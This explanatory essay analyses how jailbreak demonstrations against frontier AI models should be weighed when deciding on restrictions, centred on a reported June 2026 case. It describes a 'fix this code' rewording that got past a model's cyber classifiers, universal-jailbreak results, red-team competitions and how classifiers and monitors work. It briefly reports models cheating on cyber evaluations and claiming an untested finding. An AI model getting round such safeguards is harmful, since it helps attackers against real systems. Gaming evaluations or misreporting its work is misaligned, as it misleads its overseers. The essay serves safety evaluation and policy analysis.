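# When a jailbreak demonstration justifies restricting a frontier AI model on cyber-offence grounds

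## What a jailbreak demonstration is asked to prove

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Companies that offer these models to the public add safeguards to keep the models from helping with harmful tasks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output its safeguards should have blocked. A jailbreak demonstration is the evidence that someone has done this, usually the prompts, the model's answers and, in cybersecurity, any code the model wrote.

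In June 2026 the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary by Ben Hayum for the Washington think tank CNAS, says the US had never used such powers against an AI model before. It argues that jailbreaks should surprise nobody and that what matters is how much risk a given one carries. A demonstration like Amazon's can establish part of that risk. The rest depends on facts about other models, real computer networks and the people who would lose access, which a transcript of one model's answers doesn't contain.

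### Safeguards and the ways past them

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 went to everybody, so Anthropic had to block most of the model's hacking ability while leaving the rest usable.

Developers first protect a model during training, by showing it examples of requests it should decline and then rewarding it for handling such requests well. This changes how the model behaves but leaves the underlying ability in place. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, concedes that the right prompt can therefore bring that ability back out.

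Developers therefore add classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a two-stage check. A probe, a lightweight detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained for the purpose, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block. On most interfaces, a blocked Fable 5 user gets an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and a notice of the switch. At launch, Anthropic said these fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. In an exploit-writing benchmark, where nearly every session should trigger the classifiers, they flagged 407 of 410 sessions, after an average of 27 turns.

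Monitoring catches some of what blocking misses. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude write a short safety assessment of each conversation right after responding. On Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that a flag sends a conversation for review but blocks nothing. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, still blocks exploit-writing and still falls back to Opus 4.8 on cyber requests, though with about 60% fewer cyber blocks than the previous version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

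A jailbreak may defeat one of these layers and not the others. It may also be narrow, unlocking one behaviour or a few, or universal, unlocking a whole class of blocked behaviours with the same technique. Definitions differ on how large that class has to be. CNAS uses "universal" for text that a user can attach to almost any forbidden request, even across unrelated subjects, while Anthropic's testers use it for a jailbreak that unblocks most or all cyber tasks. Universal jailbreaks worry developers more because an attack usually takes several steps, and an attacker with a narrow technique has to find a new one at each step the classifiers block.

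A narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous, however. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an opinion article in AI Frontiers, argues this for high-risk subjects and notes that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. Anthropic accepts at least part of this argument, since its draft severity scale allows a higher grade for a narrow technique that uncovers, for example, a new critical flaw in widely used software.

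When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible and that it aims to make them slow and costly to find. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, took only a few hours to get past the launch safeguards and obtain answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. If the existence of a jailbreak were enough to justify restricting a model, it would probably justify restricting every frontier model on the market.

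### Why finding a flaw helps both sides

Suppose a bakery's online order form accepts negative quantities because the programmer forgot to block them. That missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that could let someone misuse it. A customer who orders two lemon cakes and minus two chocolate cakes at the same price owes nothing and may still receive the lemon cakes. The order is an exploit, which is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability.

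The programmer hears a rumour about this, puts a copy of the site on her laptop, places the unusual order and sees the total fall to zero. She now has a proof of concept, a demonstration that something works under chosen conditions. It shows that the flaw is real, but not that anyone could get free cakes, since the payment company may reject a bill for zero and the baker may read the order before boxing it.

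The sentence "the form accepts negative numbers" is all a programmer needs to repair a website, and nearly all a thief needs to cheat it. This overlap makes cyber harder to judge than most dangerous subjects, because a great many honest people need to know what is wrong with their code, whereas few need instructions for a nerve agent. Mozilla, for example, has spent 2026 hardening its Firefox browser with successive Claude models. Attackers benefit too, and sometimes build exploits from public reports of flaws or from the repairs themselves. Security professionals have long accepted that risk because they think defenders gain more from knowing what to fix.

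Even writing exploits has legitimate uses. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems before criminals do, and the testers deliberately work the way criminals would. The difference is who is asking and who gave permission, and a classifier that reads a conversation can seldom verify either. In biology, Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's classifier for harmless requests and still have it trigger on dual-use research, meaning work that could serve good or bad ends. A cyber classifier that triggered on dual-use work would block much of what defenders do every day.

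### Four categories and a safety margin

Anthropic's answer, in a description of the classifiers that it published in July 2026, was to sort cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | What marks it out | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Attackers gain far more than defenders, or the potential harm is very high | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
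| High-risk dual use | Professionals do it daily, but it imitates an attack | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block, until Anthropic can better tell who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | It leans towards defence | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
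| Benign | It has little or no potential for abuse | Debugging, installing security updates, responding to a break-in | Allow |

Finding vulnerabilities can count as high-risk or low-risk, depending on whether other models could find the same flaw. Two people could send Fable 5 the same request about two different programs, and one request could be high-risk and the other low-risk. The wording of the requests doesn't show which is which, so a reviewer judging how serious a bypass was has to check what other available models can find, and that changes with every release.

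Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, because classifiers make mistakes and this lets fewer harmful requests through. It calls this band the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The effect reached well into ordinary defensive work. Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use, but Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in his first tests Fable 5 handed routine incident response and basic forensic tasks over to Opus 4.8.

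A prompt that made Fable 5 do Lee's tasks itself would be a jailbreak, because the model would be doing something its classifiers were set to block, but it would be helping a company clean up after a break-in. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes jailbreaks that reach only into the margin as minor and puts every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then in that group. Anthropic was judging its own product, so others have reason to check its assessment. Whatever they find, developers block some tasks only as a precaution, so a block is not always evidence of danger.

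### From demonstration to restriction

To get from "someone jailbroke this model" to "the government should restrict it", five claims have to hold:

1. A safeguard failed.
2. The model's output is correct and useful.
3. Attackers could not get the same thing otherwise.
4. It would help them harm real systems.
5. The restriction would prevent more harm than it causes.

Any of them can be false while the other four are true. Doubts also compound. An official who is 80% sure of each of the first four, assuming the ones before it are true, should be only about 41% sure that all four are true (0.8⁴). A 41% chance that attackers have gained real help may still be worth acting on if the possible damage is grave and the restriction has few drawbacks, but the official should recognize that this means weighing harms under uncertainty.

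An answer from the model doesn't by itself show that a safeguard failed, because Anthropic means Fable 5 to answer many low-risk requests. If a researcher asks it to look over some code and it reports a common mistake, the classifiers may have worked as Anthropic intended. The answer may also have come from Opus 4.8, after a fallback notice that the researcher overlooked. This doesn't show that the model is safe, but the complaint is then about which requests Anthropic chose to allow, and the evidence for it is the model's everyday behaviour.

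Alarming output can be wrong, because models report security flaws that don't exist. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 lists as a shortcoming a case in which the model concluded that it had found a security issue from a test it never ran. Partly correct output can also be less useful to an attacker than it looks. If a model names twenty suspected flaws and only three are real, someone has to work out which three. Under Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak scores lower when the attacker still has to supply this expert judgement.

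Correct output may add nothing to the baseline, meaning what an attacker could already do with other models, tools and knowledge. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it at that moment, when by assumption no other tool could, would have given an attacker something valuable. The same output today adds nothing, because every scanner already detects the flaw. In the rating scale that the Frontier Model Forum drafted in November 2026, a gain of zero means that the jailbreak is no better than the alternatives, not that it is harmless, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

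An exploit can be new and correct and still not work against a real target. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 trials against the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, but the test left out the sandbox that Firefox puts around this component and other defences an attacker would meet on a real computer. Simulated networks have similar gaps. The ones AISI used to test Mythos 5 recorded signs of an intrusion but had no active defenders to respond. An attack that works there might also work on a badly run company network, and AISI judged that Mythos 5 could attack small, weakly secured ones once it had access to them. But a reviewer cannot tell from the demonstration alone which real networks are that weak.

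Even if all of that holds, a restriction can do more harm than good if attackers switch to another model while defenders lose the one they were using to repair their software. It can also affect more people than its drafters intended. The June 2026 order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Milder responses also have drawbacks. The company later trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than the old one did.

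## The restriction of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Amazon appears not to have published the report that led to the June order, and Anthropic says the order contained no details of the security concern behind it. Most public information about the demonstration comes from Anthropic, which described it on 12 and 30 June, and from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the report at Anthropic's request. The government's side comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the Trump administration, and from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. These sources mostly agree on the timeline but disagree about what the Amazon researchers showed and whether Anthropic refused to do anything about it.

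### Before the release

Officials were uneasy about Anthropic before anyone at Amazon tested Fable 5. In April 2026 the company had given Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model with unusual hacking ability, to 12 American technology and financial firms so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. This programme, Project Glasswing, soon grew to about 50 organisations. In early June Anthropic expanded it to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

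The expansion caused trouble with the administration. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a reconstruction for Fortune, relays a Washington Post report that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House told reporters that it first threatened export controls over a case of this kind, a couple of weeks before the Fable order. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked the access without any such threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

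Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after they disagreed over using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A White House official told Axios that this dispute was unrelated to the June order, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly linked the two.

The government seems to have at least acquiesced in the release of Fable 5. Anthropic says it received explicit approval. According to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, people close to the matter said that agencies within the Commerce Department, which later imposed the controls, had tested and approved the model days earlier. Testers from the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding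 a universal jailbreak. An administration official later complained that Anthropic had released the model knowing that a jailbreak could happen. Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that possibility at launch, and the agencies that tested the model probably knew of it too.

### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic about it first. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted attacks might harm the financial system. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy described the jailbreak to Bessent but also said he was worried about the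 cyber capabilities of every frontier model, including those of other companies.

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). No public account describes what evidence, if any, those companies had of their own.

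Accounts differ on what happened early on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration talked with Anthropic for hours but couldn't persuade it to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Washington time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further explanation.

The 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 p.m. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get government approval before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to any user abroad or any foreign national anywhere, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. US export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to a technology as an export even if that person is in California, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. the company had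 taken both models offline for everyone.

### What the Amazon researchers did

The fullest description of Amazon's report comes from Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, which helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. She wrote in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. She has helped write international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. She also strongly opposed the order, and readers have had no way to check her summary against the original.

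By her account, the researchers collected open-source code with vulnerabilities that were already publicly catalogued, and wrote new code with vulnerabilities planted in it. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, another of Anthropic's models, to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code", and Fable 5 did. The researchers took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

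Kahn (2026) explains in the Fortune article *‘Fix this code’* that this could interest an attacker because the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. The test scripts can also help an attacker. To check her repair, the programmer at the bakery can write a script that orders minus two chocolate cakes and confirms that the form now rejects the order. Running the same script against a shop that hasn't repaired the flaw would exploit it.

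Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, broadly fits this description. But it differs on several points from Moussouris's account and from Anthropic's later one, and officials described the finding as much more serious.

| | Anthropic, 12 June | Moussouris of Luta Security | Anthropic, 30 June | Officials and Sacks, in Herrera and Nolan |
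|---|---|---|---|---|
| What code did the researchers use? | A specific codebase | Open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted ones | No details | No details |
| What did the model do? | It identified a few minor flaws that were already known | It repaired the code, and the researchers made test scripts from its output | It identified a number of flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw | It gave access to dangerous cyber capabilities |
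| Was this a jailbreak? | Potentially, but a narrow one | No, it was ordinary defensive work | Yes, but a minor one | Yes, and a serious issue |
| Could Anthropic fix it? | Perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible | Only by making the model worse at defence | Yes, in over 99% of cases, with more false alarms | Yes, easily |

The most important addition in Anthropic's second account is the exploit code. On 12 June the company said only that the model had identified flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Moussouris had said on 13 June that the test scripts "could be turned into proof of concept code", according to Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). She and Anthropic may be describing the same script. But Anthropic says the model produced the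 code, while Moussouris describes several steps that people carried out by hand, and an attacker who has to do those steps needs more skill.

Anthropic wrote its first statement within hours of the order, so it may have omitted the exploit because it was rushed. Anyone who relied on that statement would still have underestimated what the model did.

The word "known" in the first statement could also mislead. If Moussouris is right, the researchers had just planted some of the flaws, so no public catalogue listed them and the model couldn't have read about them in training. Finding such flaws is better evidence of skill than recognising a famous one, although planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones. Moussouris also told the Washington Examiner that the report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code. On her account, then, the researchers didn't show that Fable 5 could give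 an attacker a new way into software that people use.

Moussouris denies that "fix this code" was a bypass, because defenders ask models for this kind of help every day. Anthropic at first told officials that the finding didn't demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, but on 30 June called it a method of bypassing the safeguards that reached only into the safety margin. This later description seems the most accurate, because Fable 5 refused to look for security problems in some code but found and repaired problems in it when the researchers reworded the request. The classifiers had failed to apply a rule consistently, even if the rule covered much harmless work.

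Fable 5's answers come from the underlying Mythos model unless it falls back to Opus 4.8. Some early reports made the finding sound worse by saying that the researchers had reached Mythos, but this means only that the classifiers let the request through. Anthropic compared the answers the researchers obtained with those of other models and found that several weaker models could match them.

Officials may have been less interested in those answers than in what else the technique could get Fable 5 to do. One told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. The administration had good reason to act quickly if rewording a request could also get Fable 5 to plan an intrusion or write ransomware, but the danger was far smaller if it worked only for requests to repair code. Moussouris's summary describes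 only code-repair requests, and the government hasn't published evidence that the technique worked for planning intrusions or writing ransomware.

### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

The administration demanded on Friday that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, according to Herrera and Nolan. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company first said the jailbreak wasn't a real issue and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic said the company hadn't refused to resolve it. Both sources may be sincere, because Anthropic did argue to officials that the technique was simple and that other models could do the same, and an official who wanted the model offline could easily have taken that as a refusal.

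Anthropic couldn't have fixed the problem in 90 minutes. Security experts told the Financial Times that a repair would take weeks of research, and Anthropic's eventual repair took more than two weeks. By Friday afternoon, the demand to "fix or withdraw" was in practice a demand to withdraw. Anthropic could have agreed to a voluntary pause, and the source who gave the administration's view claimed that this would have prevented the order. Whether it would have depends on what else officials were worried about.

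*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists concerns about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons for the order, alongside Jassy's warning. The terms of the order fit those concerns fairly well. A ban on foreign nationals would have left every American free to use the jailbreak. The order also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use and which already had fewer safeguards to bypass. Officials may have included Mythos 5 because the two versions share one model, or chosen export controls because they were the quickest power available. But the Amazon report probably wasn't the only reason for the restriction, so it would be a mistake to read the order as the government's measured judgement of that one demonstration.

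### The repair and the return

Over the weekend Sacks wrote on X that the issue, "while serious, should be easily resolved" and that the next move was Anthropic's. A US official told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could end the stand-off. Other press accounts said officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no AI developer knows how to build. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, and the Commerce Department arranged to meet three of them on Monday 15 June. The talks ended on Tuesday with the controls still in place. By Thursday, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and to develop a way to judge how dangerous future jailbreaks were.

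On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5, which had been public for three days before going offline for nearly three weeks, returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

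For Claude Fable 5's return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says the little information that may still get through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The 99% figure covers one technique, and Anthropic didn't publish how many attempts it was based on or how much they varied. A reviewer therefore can't infer from it how the classifier handles a different approach to the same task. A 99% block rate also doesn't keep out someone who can try repeatedly. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). However, Anthropic's monitoring has many chances to detect a user who triggers the classifier dozens of times, and a successful attacker would have gained only a modest benefit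 in this case.

The repair's security benefit may have been smaller still. Anthropic found that other models, including Opus 4.8, which takes over after a block, could identify the same flaws and produce the same exploit demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped the request, a blocked user might have received much the same help from it. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the repair did more to settle the dispute with the government than to keep anything from attackers. It also caused more false alarms for ordinary programmers, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

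The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models within the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". This is welcome evidence from outside the company, but it was made public in Anthropic's announcement, which did not describe the tests. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the finding is also a little awkward for the government, because testers in the department that had imposed the controls thought highly even of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed.

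Alongside the repair, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it built in response. Outside researchers could submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a new programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security problems.

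### What later versions of Fable allow

Within weeks, Anthropic began to permit much of what the repair had blocked. Opus 5, which it released on 24 July (the date on the model's system card), allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with the same rule. Anthropic reports in the Fable 5.1 system card that the model blocks far less defensive coding work than Fable 5 did, though still more than Opus 5.

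Programmers write source code, which a compiler turns into a binary that computers can run but people find much harder to read. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in binaries, because defenders usually have the source code of their own software, whereas someone attacking a commercial product often has only the binary. The distinction is imperfect, since attackers can also download the source code of open-source software. But it is easier to apply than a rule about whether other models could find the same flaw, because a classifier can detect what kind of code a user has supplied.

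Two of the outside tests of Fable 5.1 show how much the policy had changed. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack the safeguards, reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that in one the model had only identified and patched a vulnerability, which its policy now permitted. Gray Swan, another security company, ran an automated attacker on 24 scenarios, each with a single code file containing a known vulnerability. The attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and, in some scenarios, to write inputs that demonstrated them, but never to produce a working exploit. Anthropic counted all of this as allowed.

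Those results look much like what Amazon's researchers had obtained in June. The underlying model was at least as capable as before. Without safeguards, it produced full exploits in 245 of the 250 Firefox trials, up from 221 for Mythos 5. Anthropic had decided that letting everyone search source code for flaws was worth the risk, which supports Moussouris's view that the June technique was mostly useful defensive work. But that decision was Anthropic's own, and the government has not publicly withdrawn its view that the June finding was serious.

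Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, seems to keep the same division. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug*, it still blocks some vulnerability research on binaries, as Fable 5.1 did. Organisations that need more can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme. Help Net Security reports that Claude Enterprise customers outside the programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they are fixed.

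## Reproducing the demonstration and describing what it unlocked

According to Anthropic's statement on the night of the June order, the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a bypass. Engineers can't rerun a demonstration from a spoken description, so the company worked from a written report it believed was behind the order.

Anyone who receives a jailbreak report, whether a developer, a government tester or an outside expert, first has to reproduce the result and record exactly what the model did. This usually requires more than a striking transcript.

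| What to establish | What the reporter should supply | How the claim can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and safeguards answered | The date, the product and the complete response data, including any fallback notice | A weaker model wrote the answer |
| Whether the developer meant to block it | The plain request and the refusal it met, beside the version that worked | The model answers the plain request too |
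| Whether the output works | The code, the exact version of the target software and a log of the test | The code fails on a fresh copy, or appears to succeed even on a repaired one |
| How much effort and human help it took | Every attempt, including failures, and a list of the tools used and the steps people did by hand | The reviewer needs far more tries, or has to finish the work |
| How many tasks and turns the technique covers | Each task tried, the number of turns and the point at which any block came | The technique works only on the reporter's example, or stops after one answer |

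### Which model answered

Fable 5 is awkward to test because a blocked request often still gets an answer from Opus 4.8. The apps show a notice when this happens. According to Anthropic's system card, a blocked request made through the API fails by default, and the response gives a category for the refusal. Developers can turn on an automatic fallback, and the response data then records the switch. This record is much better evidence than a screenshot, which may leave out the notice. Anthropic avoided the problem in its own launch tests by running Fable 5 in a mode that blocked requests without passing them on.

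The two models are easy to confuse, partly because Opus 4.8 can itself write full working exploits, as it did in 22 of the 250 Firefox trials (8.8%). Someone who tried often enough could get impressive code from Opus 4.8 and sincerely believe it came from Fable 5. When a setup combines several models, people may also credit one model with the hard part when another did it. Gray Swan, which runs a jailbreak competition with Anthropic, lets entrants call other models but requires the model under test to do all the key intellectual work.

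A reviewer also needs more than the model's name to reproduce a result. Developers update classifiers on a different schedule from models, and the settings vary between products, so a technique that worked once may fail a few days later or in another app. A reviewer who can't reproduce a result therefore has to check whether the safeguards changed in the meantime before concluding that the reporter was wrong.

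These details were central to a public dispute in the week Fable 5 launched. A hacker known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken the model and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the answers and that the rest contained only general information already public. Anthropic also argued that the hacker had only coaxed the model into continuing after it declined, which leaves the separate classifiers running.

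Pliny had used several AI agents together, which makes Anthropic's point about authorship plausible. But the company was defending its own product, and an outsider can't check from screenshots who was right. The complete response data and an independent look at Anthropic's logs would have helped, but SecurityWeek mentions neither. The claim is best treated as unresolved. Anthropic announced at launch that it would keep all traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days and then delete it in almost all cases, so a reviewer who wants the company's record should ask for it early.

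Pliny also published what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Anthropic doesn't count this as a cybersecurity risk and publishes such prompts itself.

### Whether the model broke a rule, and whether its code works

Once the reviewer knows that Fable 5 wrote the answer, they can check whether Anthropic's policy allows it. Anthropic's list of benign uses includes fixing simple or already identified flaws, analysing malware and asking about historical vulnerabilities. Its cyber classifiers also don't cover some harmful subjects, such as scams that involve no malware and theft from cryptocurrency wallets, though other classifiers cover some of these. If Fable 5 helped to write a fraudulent email, Anthropic might have a problem, but the email would be poor evidence about the safeguards against hacking.

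The reviewer should also send the plain request, without the jailbreak, several times. If the model consistently answers it, the jailbreak added nothing. If the model answers only some of the time, the reported success may be due to a classifier that blocks the request inconsistently, and the reviewer needs to run both versions enough times to tell whether the jailbreak made a difference.

Code needs to be tested on an isolated machine. The programmer at the bakery could run her test script against both the old and repaired versions of her form. If the order goes through on both, something other than the flaw she repaired is producing the result, perhaps a mistake in the test.

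More complicated exploits can also succeed by luck or by a shortcut. ExploitBench, a benchmark that Anthropic used on Mythos 5, guards against this by running each exploit several times while rearranging the program's memory, so an exploit that depends on having seen one particular address stops working. Shortcuts are common enough to expect. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

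The reviewer should also record the furthest point the code reached, because "it works" can mean anything from a first crash to full control of a program. ExploitBench divides that path into 16 steps because many models can crash a program but can't take it over. In the Firefox trials, Opus 4.8 often gained partial control but seldom turned that into a finished exploit, and "the model exploited the browser" could describe either result.

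Researchers who tested earlier models found that jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, though how much worse varies widely between techniques. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that a jailbroken Fable 5 performs as well as Mythos 5 does with its safeguards off.

### Effort and reach

A reporter who shows one success may have had 300 failures. An unreliable technique slows an attacker down and risks detection, and it is also hard for a reviewer to confirm or rule out. If it works 5% of the time, 20 independent attempts will all fail about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A reviewer who gives up after 20 failures would wrongly reject more than a third of such reports.

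Reports tend to conflate two kinds of human help. Someone may need to know a lot about prompting language models to get past the safeguards, or a lot about security to use the output. A criminal group could buy the first skill once, as a finished script. But if an expert has to correct the output every time, the group has to keep that expert.

To find out how broadly a technique works, the reviewer has to try it on tasks the reporter didn't choose. These should include tasks that are well inside the prohibited category and that the model is capable of doing. In its own tests, Anthropic picked tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest that the safeguards had stopped the model, not that it lacked the skill.

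The reviewer should count turns as well as tasks. A jailbreak that gets a single answer about how to attack something has unlocked much less than one that keeps the model working for an hour, using tools and reacting to what it finds. The number of prompts in a test is a poor substitute for either count. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tests Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests, but these span ten categories of harm, so an overall success rate would have to be broken down by category before anyone could use it to judge cyber risk.

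### What testers got out of Fable 5

The largest test before launch was a public competition run by Gray Swan and Anthropic, which paid people for breaking the safeguards. By 5 June it had drawn about 100,000 attempts. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and only two attempts succeeded on specific tasks, both of which were simpler and had legitimate uses. According to Anthropic's system card, both attempts also had to be reworked for the particular question.

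However, these entrants attacked Opus 4.8, which was behind the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe. A private competition on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreak, but Anthropic's checks on who could enter kept the competition small.

Anthropic also estimates that the 100,000 attempts represent only about 1,000 hours of work, or 36 seconds per attempt. Entrants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, and a determined attacker could try both. The competition is good evidence that casual attempts fail, but we can't infer much from it about what a skilled team could do in a week.

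In a separate test of automated attacks, Anthropic had a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals attack Fable 5. The attacker had up to 400 turns per run and could rewind. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* gives a success rate of 5.4% against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards. Because the attacker and tasks were the same, this is the best evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were much stronger than its predecessor's.

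The tasks were mostly simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server, so the remaining 5.4% doesn't measure how often real attacks would succeed. Anthropic had also trained its classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated red-teamers, so the classifiers may do better against that sort of attacker than against an unfamiliar one.

Outside specialists had mixed results, mostly against the stand-in version of Opus 4.8. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware and failed. ALICE, another testing company, found inconsistent blocking on borderline requests but couldn't complete any of the tasks. Trajectory Labs got a Firefox exploit with a strategy it had developed against earlier safeguards and spent five days adapting to the launch version. Its jailbreaks for simpler tasks didn't work on other tasks.

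AISI got further in less time, and it was testing against Fable 5's actual launch safeguards. Its testers needed a few hours to get answers to single questions, then spent about two more days extending the approach to longer work in which the model uses tools. They sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, but couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. They were still modifying the attack when Fable 5 launched.

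Another partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, had tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests and found that Fable 5 complied with none. This is compatible with AISI's success, since its testers built an attack for the purpose. Testing with known jailbreaks mostly measures whether the developer has defended against jailbreaks that are already public.

### GPT-5.5 and the six-hour jailbreak

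AISI succeeded more completely against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's system card, the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks with tools.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check whether the final setup worked because the version it was given had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from a separate set of outside tests, though this doesn't establish that it would block AISI's attack or a variation on it.

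The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was already publicly available through ChatGPT and that its hacking ability was about level with Claude Mythos Preview's in AISI's tests. So one developer responded to a universal jailbreak of a highly capable model by patching the safeguards and continuing to sell access. Weeks later, the government restricted another company's model over what looks like a much narrower finding.

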